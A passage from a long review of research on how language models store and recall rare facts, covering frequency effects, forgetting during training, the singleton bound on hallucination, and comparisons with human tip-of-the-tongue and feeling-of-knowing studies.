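| OLMo-2 | 32 billion | 0.15 | 0.16 |

The highest correlation in the table, 0.22, means that one quantity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other (0.22 squared).

This does not contradict the steep rise in BLOOM's accuracy. Suppose half of a set of questions concern rare facts, of which a model gets 25% right, and half concern common facts, of which it gets 55% right. Despite that large difference, the correlation between being common and being right is only 0.31. Predicting that the model will get every question wrong is correct 60% of the time, and predicting that it will get only the common facts right raises that to 65%. As a score for separating right answers from wrong ones, frequency has an AUROC of 0.66 across the whole set, but only 0.5, the same as guessing, within each half.

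The figures in the table may understate the effect of frequency. Nishida and colleagues had to drop every case in which the entity linker never found the name in the training text, which removed many of the rarest names and left about 4,300 of some 30,000 combinations of fact and name. Their set also mixes facts that a model must have learned with facts it can guess.

The correlation grows with model size in Pythia, as it did for Mallen and colleagues, but shrinks in OLMo-2. One possible reason is that the correlation rises and then falls as models improve. A weak model gets nearly everything wrong, whether the fact is common or rare. A somewhat better model learns the common facts first, which raises the correlation, and an even better one begins to get rare facts right too, which lowers it. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the two families also differ in their training text and in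 how the researchers counted mentions.

### Why rarity hurts

Models might run out of room for rare facts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much small models can store by training them on invented biographies. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, none stored more than 2.3 bits per parameter. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates the size of models from their factual knowledge, cites this work as evidence for a capacity of about 2 bits per parameter and a later study by Morris and colleagues as evidence for about 3.6.

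At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters can store 14 billion bits. One birthday takes about 8.5 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 365), so this is enough for about 1.6 billion birthdays, not counting the names that go with them. However, the model also uses its parameters for much else, and the capacity figure assumes 1,000 exposures to each fact, while most facts in the long tail appear far less often.

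Two forecasts of the model size needed to learn facts show how much repetition matters. In 2022, Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated from the BLOOM models that matching human accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents would take more than 10<sup>18</sup> parameters. In 2024, Lu and colleagues estimated that a model with about 10<sup>12</sup> parameters, a million times fewer, could memorize every fact in Wikidata if it trained on the facts 100 times. The comparison is loose because the tests are different. The BLOOM forecast is also dated because it assumed that only model size would change. Training data has grown too, from hundreds of billions of tokens for the largest models of 2022 to more than 15 trillion for Llama 3.1.

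Rare facts also get less training. In their survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) point out that the amount a fact is expected to adjust the model's parameters is proportional to how often the fact appears. Between two mentions of an obscure botanist, millions of other passages adjust the same parameters and may undo what the model learned from the first. The survey also lists other possible causes. Rare names tend to break into many tokens, and a model can often predict text about an obscure person fairly well from what is typical of such people, so training does little to make it learn the individual facts.

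Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, tracked this one exposure at a time. They took partly trained versions of OLMo, the predecessor of OLMo-2, and continued training them with invented passages added to the normal text, including one about the fortieth government of Mars. Some passages appeared once, some ten times in identical form, and some ten times in different wording, always with 100 training steps between appearances. (In each step, the model processes a batch of text and adjusts its parameters once.) After every step, they measured the probability that the model gave to the right ending of each of 1,800 test sentences.

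Each exposure raised the probability immediately, but the gain faded as training continued on other text. The fading slowed over time, with the model losing about as much of its gain between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. Chang and colleagues measured the logarithm of the probability, so the probability falls roughly as a power of the number of steps. A model with 7 billion parameters gained more from each exposure than one with 1 billion, but a model gained no more per exposure late in its training than it did earlier.

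Identical copies of a fact produced larger gains at first than paraphrases did, but those gains faded faster, and the two groups ended the experiment at a similar level. Midway through OLMo's training, the rate of forgetting for test sentences that reworded the fact was 0.25 after identical copies and 0.23 after paraphrases. For sentences that required combining several statements, the rates were 0.20 and 0.15. In the latest version of the model, however, forgetting on these sentences was faster after paraphrases. Earlier experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li also found that a model needs to see a fact in varied forms before it can reliably use it in answers.

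Chang and colleagues infer a "learnability threshold" from the rate of fading, meaning a maximum interval between exposures beyond which the model can't build up knowledge of a fact. Suppose the gain from one passage disappears after 5,000 steps. If a passage about the botanist appears every 1,000 steps, the gains add up, but if one appears every 20,000 steps, the model starts from nothing each time, and longer training at the same rate won't help. This would explain why rare facts are so hard for models to learn. However, Chang and colleagues never varied the interval between exposures. They estimated the threshold by extending the fitted lines, and they acknowledge that the real threshold may be different and may vary between facts.

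Results from Gottesman and colleagues suggest that any such threshold is not sharp. They tested their largest model every 20,000 training steps for facts it had gained or lost. It learned about 8% of facts whose subject and answer had appeared together only one to ten times since the previous test, and lost about 5% of facts whose subject and answer had appeared together more than a thousand times. The way the text refers to an entity may account for some of this. Among very frequent facts, those the model got right had more passages that named both the subject and the answer explicitly instead of using words like "he" or "the team".

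How many exposures a model needs to learn a fact also depends on what else it is learning. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small models on biographies of invented people, each with a birthplace, an employer and four other attributes. The models first learned which answers are common overall, such as which cities people tend to come from. They then hit a plateau, making no visible progress for a long time before they began to learn facts about individuals. The plateau's length grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data, so even with twice as many people, each person had appeared about the same number of times by the end of the plateau.

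During the plateau, the models were learning which earlier tokens to use. To complete "James Frida Zhu is a native of", a model must use the name rather than the surrounding words, and it does so through attention, the mechanism that passes information from earlier tokens to later ones. When Zucchet and colleagues gave an untrained model the attention patterns of a trained one, the plateau disappeared.

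The plateau was also shorter when some people appeared much more often than others. The model seems to learn how to look up facts in general from the people it sees most often, which then helps it learn about everyone else. But uneven data later slowed how quickly it learned facts about the rarest people. The best results came from training on a small group first and on everyone equally afterwards.

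Later training can destroy what a model has learned. When Zucchet and colleagues continued training on biographies of new people, the models' knowledge of the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before they had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in some of the old biographies only partly reduced the loss. The attention patterns stayed stable throughout, so the models apparently still attended to the right parts of the text but had lost some of the stored facts.

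As soon as the models began to learn facts about individuals, they also began to make overconfident errors about people who were not in the training data, though they were less confident about these people than about those in the data.

### Facts that appear exactly once

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. A birthday is an arbitrary fact, meaning it can't be worked out from patterns in other facts. They prove that a base model (one that has only been through pretraining) must make errors at a certain rate on such facts, however well it was trained.

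Suppose the training text states birthdays 100 million times. Twenty million of these statements are about people whose birthday appears only once, and the other 80 million are about 4 million better-known people. The singleton rate is the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by the total number of statements, so here it is 20%.

This rate estimates how often the next statement will concern a person who isn't in the text, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If we remove one of the 100 million statements at random, there is a 20% chance that no other statement gives that person's birthday. A new statement from the same source should therefore concern a person who isn't in the text about 20% of the time.

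Suppose the model is now asked for birthdays in the same proportions. About 20% of the questions will concern people whose birthdays were not in its training text, and a guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. If the model gives a date for these people, it will almost always be wrong, so its overall error rate will be about 20%. These errors come from people missing from the text, and the number of singletons only provides an estimate of how many such people to expect. The argument doesn't imply that the model gets the singletons themselves wrong, and it may remember all of them.

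A model could avoid all errors by always replying "I don't know", but it would then be very bad at predicting text that contains actual dates, and pretraining rewards predicting text. Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing writing a true statement with recognising one. Their recognition test uses an equal mix of true birthdays and random false ones, and counts a statement as "true" if the model gives it a probability above 1/364. They show that a model's rate of false output is at least about twice its error rate on this test. For people missing from the training text, the test can do no better than chance, an error rate of one half, so nearly all the birthdays the model gives for them will be false.

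The full result includes several corrections. With probability at least 99%,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here *E* is the number of possible wrong answers to a question (364 for birthdays), *N* is the number of statements in the training text, and δ measures miscalibration. Among statements to which the model gives a probability above 1/*E*, δ is the difference between how often they occur in the model's own output and how often they occur in the training text. In the example, 2/*E* is about 0.005 and the term with *N* is about 0.015, so if δ is 0.02, the error rate must be at least 16%. With only a million statements, the term with *N* grows to about 0.12 and the minimum error rate drops to about 6%. With 10,000 statements, the minimum is below zero, so the formula places no limit on how low the error rate can be.

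Kalai and colleagues summarise their result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, one should expect errors on at least 20% of them. This is easy to misread because the singleton rate is calculated by dividing by the number of statements, not the number of people. In the example above, the rate is 20% even though 83% of the people appear exactly once. The minimum error rate also assumes that questions ask about each person as often as the text mentions them. A user who asks only about obscure people should expect a much higher error rate.

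The proof depends on several assumptions:

- Every answer is random and unrelated to the others. Birthdays come close to this, but a botanist's birthplace does not, since a surname may suggest a country.
- The training text contains no errors, and there is only one way to state each fact. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors where this fails.
- Users ask about people in the same proportions as the training text mentions them.
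- The model is well calibrated, so that δ is small. Pretraining pushes models towards this, because a model with a large δ could predict text better just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down.

The last assumption limits the result to base models. Later training can make a model both less calibrated and less prone to error. Kalai and colleagues note that a program would never make anything up if it answered only from a fixed database and otherwise said "I don't know."

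*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) made an earlier version of the argument, about models that write freely rather than answer questions. This version also assumes that no single unseen fact is much more probable than the rest. *Innovation* (2026) shows that without this assumption, the error term grows in proportion to the amount of training data, and the argument can fail to guarantee any minimum error rate.

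Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They trained very simple models, which predict each word or name only from the one before it, on 10,000 film records listing actors, title, director, genre and year. As the share of records that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of invented films in the output rose from about 0% to about 50%. The share of invented films stayed below 100% because miscalibration also rose, which the formula allows.

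They then deliberately made models overconfident by repeating some training examples. Repeating as little as 5% of the examples reduced false output by up to 40%, with a clear effect in six of eight set-ups. The repetition shifted probability towards facts the model had already learned, which made its statements more accurate even though its probabilities became less accurate.

The singleton argument leaves many errors unexplained. Kalai and Vempala point out that their argument gives no statistical reason for errors on facts that appear more than once in the training data. BLOOM still got about 75% of questions wrong when about ten documents mentioned the subject and the answer together. These errors must have other causes, such as forgetting between exposures, too few parameters, or failure to recall a stored fact.

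### Exposure, spacing and recency in people and models

The human findings have close counterparts in models, but researchers have tested some of these counterparts much better than others. The last column shows whether anyone has deliberately changed the factor and measured the effect on a model.

| Factor | People | Models | Changed on purpose in models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of exposures | Each tenfold increase helps about equally | Accuracy rises by about ten points per tenfold increase in BLOOM | Yes, but mostly all or nothing |
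| Time since the last exposure | Names met long ago are harder to recall | Gains fade, quickly at first and then slowly | Yes |
| Variety | The number of passages with a word predicts reading speed better than the number of repetitions | Facts in varied wording usually fade more slowly | Yes |
| Spacing | The best gap depends on how long the memory must last | Gains may vanish if gaps are too long | No |
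| Early learning | Words learned in childhood are easier to produce | Small models retain little from before the plateau ends | Only indirectly |

Recency seems to affect people and models similarly, but elapsed time alone doesn't make a model forget. A model forgets only when training on other text interferes with what it learned earlier, so it handles a question the same way a day or a year after training. Interference also contributes to forgetting in people, but a person can forget a name even over a year in which little happens.

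The link between spacing effects in people and in language models is so far only an analogy. Chang and colleagues always left 100 steps between exposures, so their data can't show whether another gap would have worked better. Their threshold implies only that gaps can be too long. People also remember less when the gap is too short, and nobody in these studies looked for that in a model. An easy experiment would be to add the same invented fact ten times at different intervals and test the model after different delays.

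Early learning may even have opposite effects in people and models. Zucchet and colleagues conclude that facts from before the end of the plateau do not survive into the final model. Of the facts that Gottesman and colleagues saw their model learn, the largest share came in the last 20,000 steps of training. People and models also differ in recall, because each attempt to recall a fact gives a person another exposure to it, whereas answering a question does not change a model's parameters.

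None of these studies gave people and models the same new facts the same number of times, and none used human recall to predict which of two equally rare facts a model would miss.

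## Are rare facts missing from the model, or stored but hard to recall?

Small models lack most of the Wikipedia facts that researchers have tested. The strongest models of early 2026 had stored nearly all of them but often failed to recall them when asked. The main evidence comes from Calderon and colleagues, who tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI on 2,150 facts.

One of these facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of the band Friends Again. Each fact comes with ten tasks. Two test encoding. In one, the model receives the Wikipedia passage up to the words "along with bassist" and must continue it. In the other, it receives the same passage followed by a question asking for the bassist's name. Four more are closed-book questions, which the model must answer without the passage. Two ask who the bassist was, once in wording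 close to Wikipedia's and once in everyday language, and two ask which band Paterson formed with the other three. The last four repeat these closed-book questions with four answer options each.

Every model attempted every task eight times without thinking and eight times with it. (Thinking is text that a model generates for itself before its final answer.) A model passes a task if more than half of its gradable answers are right. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of the two encoding tasks without thinking. It counts as known only if the model passes all four closed-book questions. Each fact then has one of five profiles:

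- **Direct recall**: encoded, and known without thinking.
- **Recall with thinking**: encoded, but known only with thinking.
- **Recall failure**: encoded, but not known even with thinking.
- **Encoding failure**: neither encoded nor known.
- **Inference without encoding**: not encoded, but known with thinking. The model may have worked out the answer from other facts, or the encoding tasks may have missed a stored fact.

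These are the percentages of facts with each profile in six of the models:

| Model | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure | Encoding failure | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 23.1 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 | 56.7 | 0.4 |
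| Gemma 3 1B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 85.2 | 0.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro encodes 98% of the facts and GPT-5 encodes 95%. Without thinking, however, Gemini 3 Pro encodes but fails to recall 26% of all the facts, and for GPT-5 the share is 34%. With thinking, these shares fall to 11% and 12%.

Larger Gemma 3 models store more facts and also recall a larger share of the facts they store. Between the 1-billion-parameter and 27-billion-parameter models, encoding failures fall from 85% to 23%, while recall failures rise from 13% to 32%. Calderon and colleagues take this to mean that larger models store more but do not necessarily get better at recalling what they store. But a model that stores more facts also has more facts it can fail to recall. As a share of encoded facts, recall failures fall from 91% in the smallest model to 67% in the 4-billion model and 41% in the largest.

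### Popular and rare pages

To see how rarity matters, Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the least-visited fifth. The results for Gemini 3 Pro were:

| | Popular pages | Rare pages |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Recalled without thinking, if encoded | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Recalled with or without thinking, if encoded | 95.9% | 83.4% |

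In the middle row, the odds of failing to recall an encoded fact without thinking are 15.4 to 84.6, or 0.18, for popular pages and 36.7 to 63.3, or 0.58, for rare pages. The odds are about 3.2 times as high for rare pages.

The human odds ratios for famous faces and places come from a similar comparison, because they also exclude names that people did not believe they had in memory. In both sets of results, less familiar items are harder to recall among those that are stored. The effect sizes are not comparable because the studies measured familiarity and failure differently. The human study had people rate how often they had retrieved each name, and counted a tip-of-the-tongue state as a failure. The model study ranked pages by visits, and counted missing any of four questions as a failure.

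Gemini 3 Pro encodes nearly all the facts from both rare and popular pages, with a gap of five percentage points, but the odds that a fact is missing are more than 11 times as high for rare pages. This ratio is very uncertain because each group has only about 430 facts, and only about two from popular pages are missing. Rarity still clearly predicts which facts the model lacks, though it lacks few. Out of 100 facts from rare pages, about 5 are missing, 35 are stored but not recalled without thinking, and 60 are recalled. For popular pages, the figures are about 0.5, 15 and 84. Recall failures thus make up roughly four-fifths of the difference between rare and popular pages.

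Thinking narrows the recall gap between popular and rare facts from 21 to 12.5 percentage points, and Calderon and colleagues conclude that it helps most where recall is weakest. Rare facts gain more points, but the model also fails to recall more of them directly, so there are more to recover. Thinking recovers 73% of the popular facts that the model could not recall directly and only 55% of the rare ones. The gap widens when measured in odds, with the odds of recalling a popular fact rising from 3.2 to about 4.7 times the odds of recalling a rare one.

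### Questions asked backwards

Berglund and colleagues called one-way recall like that in the Oasis example the "reversal curse". It also appears in GPT-5's results. Among encoded facts, GPT-5 passes both questions in the original direction (who was the bassist?) 82.9% of the time, but both reversed questions (which band did Paterson form?) 74% of the time.

When the models can choose from four options, reversed questions are no longer harder. They were easier than the others for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the remaining four. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have stored the connection in both directions and that only recall fails.

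A one-way connection could produce the same result. Once "Love and Money" is on the list of options, the model can start from the band and check whether it leads to Paterson, the direction in which Wikipedia states the fact. Thinking may help in a similar way, by bringing up band names to check one by one. With thinking, GPT-5's gap between the two directions shrinks from 9 points to 2. So the multiple-choice results are good evidence that the model has stored the fact, but weaker evidence that it has stored a link from the bassist to the band.

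### How much depends on the tests?

A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two tasks, but as known only if it answers all four questions correctly. This difference alone makes recall look worse than storage. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each task or question, with or without the passage, and the results are independent. It would meet the standard for encoding 99% of the time but the standard for knowing only 66% of the time, so it would seem to have a large recall problem even though removing the passage made no difference.

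The rule can exaggerate the effect of rarity in the same way. If the model passes 95% of tasks about popular facts and 85% of tasks about rare facts, the two groups differ by 2 percentage points in encoding and by 29 in knowing.

Real results are not independent, since a model that gets one question about Paterson right is likely to get the next one right too. But requiring correct answers in both directions clearly lowers the score. GPT-5 passes the original pair of questions for 82.9% of encoded facts and the reversed pair for 74%, but all four for only about 65%. When questions run in the same direction as Wikipedia, GPT-5 therefore fails on about 17% of encoded facts, not 35%. That is still a substantial failure rate, and it is the fairer measure of how much a model loses without the passage.

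Some of the encoded facts might be lucky inferences from the passage. But when Calderon and colleagues raised the pass mark from 50% to 99%, the strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts. They also found that in models trained to think, thinking recovers 40% to 65% of the encoded facts the models could not recall directly, but less than 20% of facts that were not encoded. If the encoding test mostly detected lucky inferences, thinking should have helped about equally with both groups. Part of the difference may be because facts that fail the encoding test are harder in general.

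Everyday rewording made no significant difference to the overall pass rates. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding by Nishida and colleagues that a different name for the same subject often changes the answer, because the rewordings here kept the names the same. Comparing overall rates would also miss changes in individual answers if as many improved as got worse.

The most important limit is that all the facts come from Wikipedia, which Calderon and colleagues used because developers are likely to favour it as training text. A page with few visitors may have been used in training several times, with copies elsewhere on the web, so page views are a poor guide to how often a model was trained on its contents. A leading model has probably stored a botanist's birthplace if it is given on even a short Wikipedia page. But these results are weak evidence about a birthplace that appears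 only in one local history, which is presumably much more likely to be missing from the model.

### Right answers that a model almost never gives

Another way to look for stored facts is to check how a model ranks possible answers. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. In sampling, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01.

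They scored six candidate answers, of which "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses" were right and four were wrong, giving eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The model's score is the share of pairs in which the right answer ranks higher. (AUROC uses the same calculation, but across questions.) Gemma 2 ranked three of the eight pairs correctly when they scored each answer by the model's probability of producing it, and five when they showed the model each answer and measured how likely it was to call the answer true. A probe ranked all eight correctly.

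They define hidden knowledge as how much better a ranking of answers based on a model's internal computations is than any ranking based on its output probabilities. They used about 1,700 questions on authors, spouses, manufacturers and record labels, and tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers and added the right one if it was missing. The internal rankings came from probes trained on other questions, so the probes could not simply have learned the answers. On average, the probe's score was 40% higher than the best score from the outputs. The advantage was 57% for Gemma 2 but only 14% for Llama 3, mainly because Llama 3 was already good at judging answers it was shown.

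For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was right. In about one in six of these (9% of all questions), the probe still ranked the right answer above every wrong one. For the rest, the fact may be missing from the model, or the probe may have been unable to detect it.

This limits what repeated attempts can achieve. The models' normal answers were right 21.2% of the time. Letting the probe choose from the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%, or to 32% when the right answer was always among the choices. Gekhman and colleagues didn't test larger models because of the cost of sampling and grading so many answers.

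### Why thinking helps with simple facts

Nobody can deduce the name of Love and Money's bassist, so it isn't obvious why thinking should help a model produce it. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied three models whose thinking can be switched on and off, so they could compare the same stored facts with and without thinking. They asked each model 1,000 questions from each of two tests, up to 100 times per question, and counted how often at least one answer was right.

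Every model did better with thinking than without it on both tests, even after 100 attempts per question, and the lead often grew with the number of attempts. If thinking only made already likely answers somewhat likelier, 100 attempts without it should have nearly closed the gap. On the harder test, thinking nearly doubled the share of questions that Qwen3-32B answered correctly at least once. Most of these questions ask for a single fact. The few that require reasoning or several steps did not gain noticeably more from thinking, though there were too few for a precise comparison.

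Part of the benefit comes from extra computation. A model does a fixed amount of computation per token, so it does more computation when it generates more tokens before answering. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy was still higher than without thinking, rising from 20.6% to 26.2% on one test and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the gain can't come only from being in thinking mode. On the harder test, accuracy peaked at about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined, and filler never matched real thinking.

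The content of the thinking accounts for much of the rest. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts the model had mentioned while thinking, removed any statement that linked the answer to the question, and gave the remaining list to the model with thinking switched off. The list recovered most of the benefit. They call this factual priming and compare it to how one idea brings related ideas to mind in people. For the botanist, recalling a university and a few colleagues might make the right town more likely to follow. But the model generates these facts itself, so some can be false. When the thinking contained false facts, the final answer was much more likely to be false too.

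Thinking also makes answers more consistent in models trained to use it. Calderon and colleagues found that, with thinking, these models more often got at least one of eight answers right and more often got most of the eight right. The Gemma models, which have no such training and were told to reason step by step, also got at least one answer right more often, but they were right less consistently. For them, thinking may mostly have produced more varied guesses.

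Training can improve recall further. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) rewarded the open model GPT-OSS-20B for right answers to trivia questions. Its accuracy rose from 60.1% to 70% on new questions from the same collection, and from 30.7% to 34.9% on questions from real Google searches. On SimpleQA, a test of much harder facts, it rose from 3.5% to 4.1%, which could be chance. The training included few, if any, of the tested facts, so most of the improvement probably reflects better recall or better guessing. The model often reached the right answer earlier in its reasoning, but the reasoning was not visibly better. The SimpleQA result suggests that a model of this size lacks most of those facts, or that this kind of training doesn't help the model recall them.

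### One correct token

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) give a model much less help. They begin its response with the first token of the right answer and let it write the rest. They tested 16 open models, from 270 million to 72 billion parameters, on three sets of English questions. Their main results leave out one-token answers, because the cue would be the whole answer.

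The cue corrected 22% of the smallest model's errors and between 40% and 49% of errors in 13 of the 16 models. Larger models made fewer errors, but the cue corrected about the same share of their errors. It also made some correct answers wrong, from 4% in the largest Llama model to 37% in the smallest Gemma model.

They chose the first token because this is where a model is most uncertain. They measured uncertainty as entropy, which is close to zero when one token has nearly all the probability and rises as the probability spreads over more tokens. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, entropy was highest at the first token of the answer and then dropped sharply, because a name has few possible endings once it has begun. First-token entropy predicted whether the answer would be right almost as well as the average entropy over the whole answer. Across the 16 models, the AUROC of first-token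 entropy ranged from 0.63 to 0.83.

One objection to treating the corrected errors as recall failures is that the cue gives away part of the answer. Anyone told that the host of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris. The average cue was three to four characters long, and longer cues helped more, as they would if the models were using them as hints. A random token lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points on average, and a plausible but wrong first token lowered it by 7 to 15 points in two Llama models. These results show that not just any opening helps, but they don't answer the objection, because a wrong token would also lower accuracy if the models were using it as a hint.

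Sok and colleagues therefore designed a crossed-cue control. They paired questions with the same type of answer, such as two questions about places, and cued the model on each question with either the first token of its correct answer or the first token of its partner's. Before the cue, the model had to assign the two tokens about equal probability. They used only questions for which the correct first token was not among the most probable tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. If the cue worked only as a hint about the type of answer, a model asked where the 1900 Olympics were held should continue "L" into "London" as confidently as it continues "P" into "Paris".

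The four models tested continued the right token more confidently in 60% to 67% of cases, where chance would give 50%. This is clear evidence that the models had stored some of the facts, but the effect is modest. Suppose a model always favours the right token when it has stored the fact and is equally likely to favour either token when it has not. A rate of 60% would then mean it had stored the fact in 20% of cases, and 67% would mean about a third. These questions are deliberately difficult, so the share of stored facts among ordinary errors is probably higher.

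Even the preference for the right start might reflect a loose association between the question's topic and a name, rather than the fact itself. If a question is about a Japanese poet, the model may continue more confidently from the start of a Japanese name than from the start of an English one, whether or not it has stored who wrote the poem. Matching the two tokens' probabilities removes some of this effect. In one model, the researchers also matched answers by narrower types, such as cities with cities, and the preference shrank only slightly. Neither step removes every such association.

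Sok and colleagues also compared the cue with step-by-step reasoning. When the Llama model with 8 billion parameters reasoned this way, at least one of 16 attempts was right for 77% of the errors that the cue corrected, compared with 59% of all errors. For the model with 70 billion parameters, the figures were 62% and 47%. The cue and reasoning thus tend to help with the same questions. Sok and colleagues treat a single correct answer in 16 attempts as a sign that the fact is encoded. They attribute this test to Calderon and colleagues, who in fact measure encoding without step-by-step reasoning and require most answers to be right. One correct answer in 16 could easily be a lucky guess, so the overlap is weaker evidence of encoding than Sok and colleagues suggest.

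Finding the right start without being given it is much harder. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, starting the answer with each of the 26 letters and ten digits produced a right answer among the 36 results for 64% of questions, but choosing among them by the model's own probabilities raised accuracy only from 50% to 52%. When the model had originally begun with the wrong character, it was more confident continuing from the right character than from most of the others, but usually less confident than when continuing from its own wrong one. A model can therefore rate the right answer above a random wrong one but below the wrong answer it was going to give.

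### Is this a tip-of-the-tongue state?

Calderon, Gekhman, Sok and their colleagues all compare their results to the tip-of-the-tongue state. The comparison is useful, but it fits some features of the state much better than others.

It fits recognition best. Like the woman who picked out the actor's name, models choose the right answer from a set of options for reversed questions they can't answer unaided. Calderon and colleagues define recognition in models as identifying the right fact among alternatives. People and models may both be able to do this because the options give them a new starting point for recall.

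Cues also help both people and models. Similar-sounding words helped people only if they felt sure they knew the answer. The effect in models is more gradual. The first-token cue corrected 66% of errors when the right token had been the model's second to fifth choice, and 30% when it had ranked below the top thousand. A list of similar-sounding words is a weak and partly hidden aid, whereas a token can contain most of a name. Giving people the first syllable would be a closer equivalent.

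More effort can help a person find a missing word, and thinking helps a model recall a stored fact. In both cases, related facts may prompt the recall. But repeating "Let me think." hundreds of times can also improve a model's recall, and this has no obvious human counterpart.

Partial information is harder to judge. People in a tip-of-the-tongue state often name the right first letter, though some may be guessing. In about two-fifths of the two Llama models' errors, the correct answer's first token was among the leading candidates. But an uncertain model can have nine or more leading candidates, so the correct token will sometimes be among them by chance.

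Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Before the Word*, looked for partial information inside three small models by giving them descriptions of 200 everyday objects without the names. In the middle layers, the hidden states produced by a description were more similar to those produced by the object's name than to those produced by other names. Copying the states for a whole description into another prompt made the name more likely, but copying the state at a single position had little effect. An attempt to have the model put the state into words did barely better than chance. The three models differed in whether this information was as consistent when they failed to name the object as when they succeeded.

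The comparison doesn't hold for the stage at which recall fails. On the transmission deficit account, a person in a tip-of-the-tongue state has already selected the right word but can't retrieve its sounds. A language model has no separate store of word forms, as Cárdenas Piepereit points out. Its first token helps determine which answer it will give, and the rest usually follows easily. A model that begins "BMW" instead of "Volvo" has therefore failed at an earlier stage, by selecting the wrong answer. It finishes its sentence with that name, whereas the person stops and says that the name won't come.

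These studies also don't measure anything like the feeling that a word is about to come back. The closest candidate is the entropy of the first token, which rises when a model is likely to be wrong. But a model asked for a botanist's birthplace may spread its probability over many towns either because it stored the answer and can't recall it or because it never stored it. A person in a tip-of-the-tongue state feels sure of knowing the word but uncertain what it is, and entropy captures only the uncertainty.

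## How do people judge whether they know something they cannot recall?

People who can't recall a name usually still have an opinion about whether it is in memory. Psychologists call this the feeling of knowing, a judgment that they could recognise or produce an answer they have not yet given. A tip-of-the-tongue state is an especially strong form of this feeling. If the feeling comes from checking memory itself, people can tell whether a name is stored or missing, a difference that the entropy of a model's first token does not reveal. If people infer the feeling from other clues, it may be wrong whenever those clues mislead.

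### Hart's three-step test

The standard procedure comes from Hart's *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience* (1965). People first try to answer general knowledge questions, such as which planet is the largest in the solar system. For each question they miss, they judge whether they would recognise the answer. They then take a multiple-choice test on the missed questions. In two experiments, with 22 and 16 people, Hart found that the judgments predicted fairly accurately which answers people would recognise.

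Dozens of studies have since used versions of this procedure. Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984), in *Accuracy of Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments for Predicting Perceptual Identification and Relearning*, describe the usual accuracy of these judgments as reliably better than chance but far from perfect. In their first experiment, 32 students answered questions until they had missed 21, then ranked them by how likely they thought they were to recognise the answer. The ranking had a gamma correlation of 0.29 with success on a four-option test.

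Gamma, which is closely related to AUROC, is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, leaving out ties. The ten-question example with an AUROC of 0.79 has 19 pairs in the right order and 5 in the wrong order, so its gamma is 14/24, or 0.58. A gamma of 0.29 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65. This means that when a student later recognises the answer to only one of two missed questions, it is the one they felt more strongly that they knew about 65% of the time.

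Multiple-choice tests probably make the feeling look less accurate than it is, since people can guess correctly or rule out the other options. Nelson and colleagues therefore also flashed the correct answer on a screen, starting at about 27 milliseconds and lengthening each flash slightly until the student could read it. Students needed slightly fewer flashes for answers they had felt more sure of knowing, but the relationship was even weaker (a gamma of −0.16).

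A person's own feeling is not even the best available predictor. Nelson, Leonesio and colleagues (1986), in *A Comparison of Three Predictors of an Individual's Memory Performance*, combined data from the earlier work with a new group, for a total of 168 students. They compared three ways of predicting how a student would do on missed questions:

| Predictor | Average gamma |
|---|---|
| How many other people could recall the answer | 0.38 |
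| The student's own feeling of knowing | 0.28 |
| The average feeling of knowing among other people | 0.12 |

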